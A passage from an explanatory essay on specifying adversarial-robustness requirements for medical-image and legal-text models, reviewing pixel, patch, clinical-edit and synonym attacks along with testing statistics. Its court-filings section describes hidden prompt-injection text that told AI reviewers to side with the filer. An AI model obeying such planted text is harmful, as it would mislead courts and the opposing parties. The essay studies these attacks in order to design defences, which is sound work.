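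4. What must stay correct: the decision, the reported concepts, or both?
5. How often may the model fail under attack?
6. What happens if it fails more often than that?

A requirement of "95% adversarial accuracy" answers only question 5. A model could meet it against changes so small that saving the image erases them, and still fail every time someone sticks a patch on the camera.

### Who would alter a chest X-ray

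Suppose a hospital wants to buy a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that triages chest X-rays. Its concept predictor g estimates findings such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A linear head then uses these estimates to put the X-ray in an urgent or routine queue.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that the main motive for an attack is money. American hospitals and doctors already practise "upcoding", choosing the billing codes that pay most, and insurers spend millions of dollars to find unjustified codes. One estimate put the cost of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers and regulators to start asking for an algorithm to confirm diagnoses, which would give several parties a reason to mislead the algorithm.

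| Who gains | What they want | Error in the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital paid per procedure | A finding that justifies a CT scan or biopsy | False concept |
| An insurer | Fewer procedures | Missed disease |
| A company testing a cancer drug | Smaller measured tumours | Understated concept |

The experiments tested the idea on three classifiers, each built from a standard ResNet-50 network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) could change each pixel by up to 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The black-box attacks used changes computed on a separately trained network of the same design. Other tests pasted visible patches onto the images. The control patches came from real images that the model classified most confidently.

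| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last chest X-ray figure shows why a triage requirement shouldn't use overall accuracy. With that patch, the model's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one) was 0.539, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model could barely recognise the disease, but its accuracy stayed at 92.1%, which is possible only if one class, presumably the normal X-rays, dominates the test set. The hospital needs to base its requirement on the failure rate among diseased patients.

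These networks are old, but *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a newer paper on malaria microscopy, reviews similar results. In the earlier work it covers, a lung-scan network was 98.91% accurate until it was attacked, and radiology models read diseased scans as normal. All of this evidence comes from experiments. Finlayson and colleagues call their fraud scenarios hypothetical, so their results show only that such fraud is feasible.

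### Where the attacker can reach the image

An X-ray passes from the scanner through the hospital's network to the model, and anyone with access to the file on the way can run a pixel attack. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner should immediately store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If the file changes later, its hash no longer matches the stored one. A third party should keep the hashes, because the hospital or the insurer may be the attacker.

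A hash doesn't detect changes made before the scanner records the image. In one scenario, an eye doctor sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens, and every patient then appears to need treatment. A hash also doesn't detect a backdoor in a purchased network, like the one Baniecki and Biecek planted in skin-lesion models.

Swapping in another patient's X-ray is easier than computing an adversarial example, but also easier to catch. X-rays often show features unique to the patient, so software can compare a new one with the patient's earlier images. An adversarial change leaves those features intact, so this comparison would miss it. The hospital should list every attack that could still get past such checks and test each one separately.

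### Changes that should alter the answer

A pixel budget is an approximate way to ensure that an altered X-ray still shows the same thing. To check it, radiologists can read a mixture of altered and unaltered X-rays without knowing which are which. If they report different findings on the altered ones, the budget is too large. Some disagreement is normal, since even specialists disagree about many images. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker would choose these borderline cases, where a reviewer can't prove the model wrong. The test set should therefore contain many of them. If one X-ray in ten is borderline and all the failures occur there, a 1% overall failure rate means a 10% failure rate on the X-rays an attacker would pick.

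*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) changed the clinical findings instead of the pixels. It used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with written reports. A consultant radiologist listed phrases that indicate each of six classes: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The team grouped these phrases into 17 clinical concepts. The attack then takes four steps.

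1. Convert the report into a list of 17 zeros and ones.
2. Change the list. An inter-class change varies the signs of the same disease, for example by replacing "fluid" with "meniscus sign". An outer-class change adds signs of a second disease.
3. Remove and insert sentences so that the report matches the new list.
4. Generate a new X-ray from the edited report, using a Stable Diffusion image generator adapted to chest X-rays.

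This produced 14,360 images from 3,590 test X-rays. The team tested seven ordinary image networks on these images, none of them concept models. After an inter-class change, a network was correct if it still predicted the original class. After an outer-class change, it was correct only if its two highest-scoring classes were the original and the added class. The networks failed on 47.3% of the inter-class images, 88.2% of the outer-class images and 80.1% of all images.

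Rafferty and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that networks which resist ordinary attacks can be vulnerable to clinical ones. Picking two of the six classes at random gives the right pair one time in 15 and so fails 93% of the time, which means the networks did little better than chance on the outer-class images. Their average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55 on the generated images, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 on real X-rays. The generator may have drawn the findings badly, or the networks may fail on any synthetic X-ray. Generating images from the unedited reports would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

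The scoring rule adds to the problem. More than half of the outer-class images started from healthy X-rays, and the rule requires the network to rank "healthy" and the new disease as its top two. An X-ray that shows pneumonia isn't healthy, yet a network that ranked pneumonia first and pleural effusion second would count as fooled, even though it had recognised the change.

CoRPA images also need a separate test from pixel attacks, because adding a disease changes the correct answer. They could still help test a CBM. A radiologist would first confirm that the generated X-ray shows the intended findings, and the tester would then compare those findings with g's output.

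*Jekyll* (2021) proposes visible changes to medical images that mislead doctors as well as models. If a forged X-ray convincingly shows a tumour, a model that outputs "tumour" has classified the image correctly. Making the model more robust wouldn't help, so the hospital has to check that the image is genuine.

### Separate limits for missed disease and false concepts

The triage model needs limits on both its decisions and its concepts, because an attack can change either one alone, as in the false bone spur on the knee X-ray. The limits below are illustrative.

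| | Missed disease | False concept |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | An urgent X-ray moves to the routine queue, or its urgent finding disappears | At least one absent finding appears as present |
| X-rays to test | Urgent cases, with a separate sample for each disease | All kinds, including healthy ones |
| Aim of the attack | Lower the urgent score, or erase the finding | Introduce a finding, with and without holding the queue fixed |
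| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1% | 5% |
| Reason | A delay can kill the patient | A radiologist can compare the finding with the X-ray, but it may still justify an unnecessary scan |

Both rates should be calculated only on X-rays that the model handles correctly before the attack, and the developer should report ordinary errors separately. The limit for false concepts applies to the share of X-rays with at least one false concept, rather than to each concept separately. If each of 17 absent concepts had an independent 1% chance of appearing, about 16% of X-rays would show at least one false concept.

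An attacker with full access to the image and the model would probably defeat any current CBM far more often than the requirement allows. The white-box attack reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier to zero, and adversarial training only partly protected Hoffmann and colleagues' bird networks. The hospital should therefore expect the model to fail the test and decide beforehand how to respond.

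One option is to refuse any X-ray whose hash doesn't match, which closes the attack route. Another is to limit the harm an error can do. If a radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours, a successful attack can delay a diagnosis but can't prevent it. The hospital can also forbid staff to use the model's findings as evidence for billing, which removes the motive for introducing a false one. The developer may retrain the model and try again, but needs new test images because the old ones have already influenced the design. The developer shouldn't make the model pass by shrinking the attack budget.

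Relying on radiologists to notice an attack requires evidence that they can. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested one diagnostic model with images from a generative network and called for further work on how such images affect radiologists' diagnoses.

### What 300 attacked X-rays can show

Suppose a tester attacks 300 independently sampled urgent X-rays and none of the attacks succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any test without failures, this 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

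A test that allows no failures will reject many good models. Passing any of the tests in the table gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| X-rays attacked | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |

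The tester has to choose the row before starting. If they plan 299 X-rays, see one failure and then add 174 more, the model gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The X-rays also have to be independent. CoRPA made four images from each X-ray, so its 14,360 images contain much less information than images from 14,360 patients would. An X-ray that the tester attacks many times still counts as one case, and that case is a failure if any attempt succeeds, as in Carlini's test of AmI.

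Large samples are hard to find for rare diseases. The CoRPA test set includes only 187 X-rays with pneumothorax and 143 with cancer. Even with no failures, these samples would support upper limits on the failure rate no lower than 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

The result applies only to the attack that the tester used. If 300 X-rays withstand 20 steps of PGD, the failure rate under 1,000 steps could be 50%. A certificate, by contrast, covers every change within its budget. If all 300 X-rays receive a certificate, the tester can conclude that fewer than about 1% of similar X-rays lack one. But the certificate doesn't cover changes outside its budget, such as a patch or a slight rotation. Current methods may not even be able to certify robustness to pixel changes of 0.02, since Manginas and colleagues could not certify any driving frames at 0.001.

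### A model that reads court filings

A court might use a model to send filings to the right department, or to predict the outcome of a case from the written facts. The person who gains from an error is usually a party to the case, who wants a faster route or a more favourable prediction and also writes the filing. A hash can't detect this manipulation, because the attacker controls every word before the court receives the document. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses this threat model, keeping the question to the model fixed and letting the attacker alter only the document, with typing errors or synonyms.

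Attacks on legal software have already happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a plaintiff in Connecticut hid tiny white text in a motion, telling any AI model that reviewed it to agree with him. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, and that the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. The judge still withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, because the attempt itself was an abuse. Brazil's labour courts do use an AI system, which flagged a similar hidden instruction in May 2026 before the model processed it. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*.

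Hidden instructions target language models that follow instructions, though some of these models can resist them. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that when journalists gave the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT, it ruled against the plaintiff and wrote that it had ignored the hidden text. An ordinary classifier wouldn't follow such an instruction, but the hidden words would still be part of its input. The court can require that the model receive only what a person sees on the page. Software can check this by comparing the file's text with text read from an image of the page. The network that reads the image is another neural component, so a clerk should review any mismatch instead of letting the software correct it automatically.

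### Why a pixel budget doesn't work for text

A requirement can limit how much an image's brightness values change, for example to 0.02, but text has no comparable scale. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because adding "not" to one sentence may reverse a case, while adding a ten-page annex of standard terms may change nothing. The requirement for a legal system should therefore list the permitted changes. One such change is a rewording that keeps the facts, the parties, the claims and the requested remedy the same, so that a competent lawyer would give the same answer before and after.

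For *Knowledge is Power* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked legal experts for edits that rarely or never affect the judgment. Their list includes masking an article, a punctuation mark or an auxiliary verb. It also includes masking most prepositions, but not "of", which can indicate ownership, or "for", which can indicate purpose. The experiments used cases from the European Court of Human Rights and clauses from American contracts. Legal-BERT, a language model pretrained on legal texts, changed fewer than 0.5% of its human-rights predictions under any of these edits. Masking any single word changed 11.3% of its predictions on contract clauses, but this can remove the only word that identifies a clause's topic, such as "vegetables" in a clause about agriculture. The paper's text also states that irrelevant changes alter at least 14.4% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but its table contradicts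 this.

These are average rates over many edits, and an attacker needs only one edit that works. *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (Raj and Devi, 2023) tests an attack that searches for such an edit. The attack deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it. It then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms, and keeps the result if a separate model rates the edited text as similar enough to the original. The table shows accuracy for Legal-BERT and for H-BERT, which processes the whole document in overlapping pieces.

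| Cases | Model | Unattacked | Attacked | Attacked, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Legal-BERT | 83.4% | 36.3% | 64.1% |
| | H-BERT | 81.0% | 39.2% | 69.3% |
| US Supreme Court | Legal-BERT | 76.5% | 41.7% | 52.7% |
| | H-BERT | 78.0% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| Supreme Court of India | Legal-BERT | 63.4% | 25.3% | 52.0% |
| | H-BERT | 74.9% | 37.2% | 58.3% |

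The European and Indian tasks each have two possible answers, so the attacked models did worse than random guessing. Adversarial training lowered these two models' accuracy on unattacked cases by at most 3.4 percentage points, a much smaller drop than for the bird photographs, and sometimes raised it. Raj and Devi don't make clear whether they computed new attacks against the retrained models. If they reused the old ones, the last column overstates the retrained models' robustness.

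Some of the successful attacks may not preserve meaning. In an example from the Indian data, "failed to tell" became "faulted to tell", which is ungrammatical and arguably means something else. A rewording's similarity score had to exceed only 0.5. A court's test should have lawyers read a sample of the successful rewordings, discard those that change the meaning, and report how many they discarded.

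Legal-BERT also has a weakness that can be exploited without substituting synonyms. In these experiments it processed only the last 512 tokens of each document, while the US Supreme Court cases average 5,853 words. A party could keep damaging facts out of those 512 tokens by adding a long standard annex at the end.

### Additions that the law treats as irrelevant

*J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Chinese criminal cases. Each model read the facts and had to choose the right crime from four that lawyers easily confuse. The attacks added or replaced text without changing the legally relevant facts. The results below are ranges of relative accuracy loss, from tests of five models on 3,323 cases.

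| Change to the text | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words replaced by ordinary synonyms | Below 1% |
| Legal terms replaced by legal synonyms | 5% to 10% |
| A sentence about a dark night, "a perfect time for murder" | 0.5% to 5% |
| An earlier crime by the same person | 2% to 36% |
| A lawyer's or judge's opinion that the crime was a different one | 19% to 44% |

A legal test needs legal expertise, because a tester who tried only ordinary synonyms in this study would have found almost no problem. The planted opinion did the most damage and is the easiest attack for a party to write, since filings are full of opinions. Farui, a model trained for legal work, was the most accurate of the five, but the planted opinion lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to as low as 55.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step through the elements of the crime didn't reliably help. The models, which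 include GPT-3.5 and a version of LLaMA3, are several generations old, so Hu and colleagues' attacks are a better guide for a new test than their accuracy figures.

If the court's model is a CBM, the test should cover its concepts too. An attack could reverse a concept such as "filed within the deadline" without changing the model's prediction, and a clerk might then accept a late filing. For routing, a failure rate of 5% may be tolerable because the receiving department can send back a misrouted filing. The limit should be stricter for outcome predictions because they can influence a judge. The fallback is also simpler, since if the model fails, the court withholds the prediction and the judge reads the filing without it.

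### A risk score needs a test of the records

The reoffending score described at the beginning adds one point for each of three recorded facts, so we can work out the effect of a false entry without testing an attack. The threat is a false record, so the requirement should specify who can edit each entry and who checks it.

The sampling calculation applies to the records instead of the model. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no false entry, probably fewer than about 1% of all records are false. But an attacker has reason to falsify only the records where a single point changes the decision, not random ones, so the court should check every record where a single point matters in this way.

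Checking that each entry is accurate isn't always enough. Finlayson and colleagues describe billing codes that are each truthful but together produce an unusually high payment. Since no record is false, the insurer has to change the rule that sets payments from the codes.

### Attackers or a new scanner

Finlayson and colleagues' strongest argument for strict requirements is that medical systems share weaknesses and keep them for years. Most medical image models start from the same few pretrained networks, so an attack that works in one hospital may work in many. Hospitals also update software slowly. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a disease coding system from 1978. An attacker who finds a weakness can therefore use it repeatedly, choosing the patients for whom it pays most.

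The reply is that ordinary changes harm more patients than attacks do. Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks lost over 30 percentage points of accuracy when only the image compression changed. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (Nasim, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes the bias field, an uneven brightness that can come from faulty image acquisition and can mislead chest X-ray models. Legal models have the same problem when a new judge writes in a different style. Chen and colleagues found that Legal-BERT relied heavily on punctuation and function words, which vary from writer to writer.

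A hypothetical hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, 5,000 of which show urgent disease, and its model misses 5% of the urgent cases.

| Event | Additional missed patients per year |
|---|---|
| A new scanner raises the miss rate from 5% to 8% | 150 |
| Someone attacks 10 urgent X-rays | At most 10 |
| Someone attacks 250 urgent X-rays | At most 250 |
| Adversarial training raises the ordinary miss rate from 5% to 6% | 50 |

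With ten attacks a year, adversarial training would harm more patients than it protects, and the hospital should spend its effort on the scanner. With 250, the conclusion could reverse. Nobody has measured how often people attack medical models. Unlike the scanner's behavior, the attack rate also depends on incentives, because fraud becomes more attractive once it works.

The hospital can reduce this uncertainty by starting with the measures that don't lower accuracy. Hashes stop attacks on stored files whether there are ten or 250 of them. Having radiologists read a sample of unaltered X-rays from each new scanner before the model goes into use would reveal a rise in missed disease. Adversarial training is worthwhile only against the attack routes that remain open, and only if it prevents more missed diagnoses than it causes.
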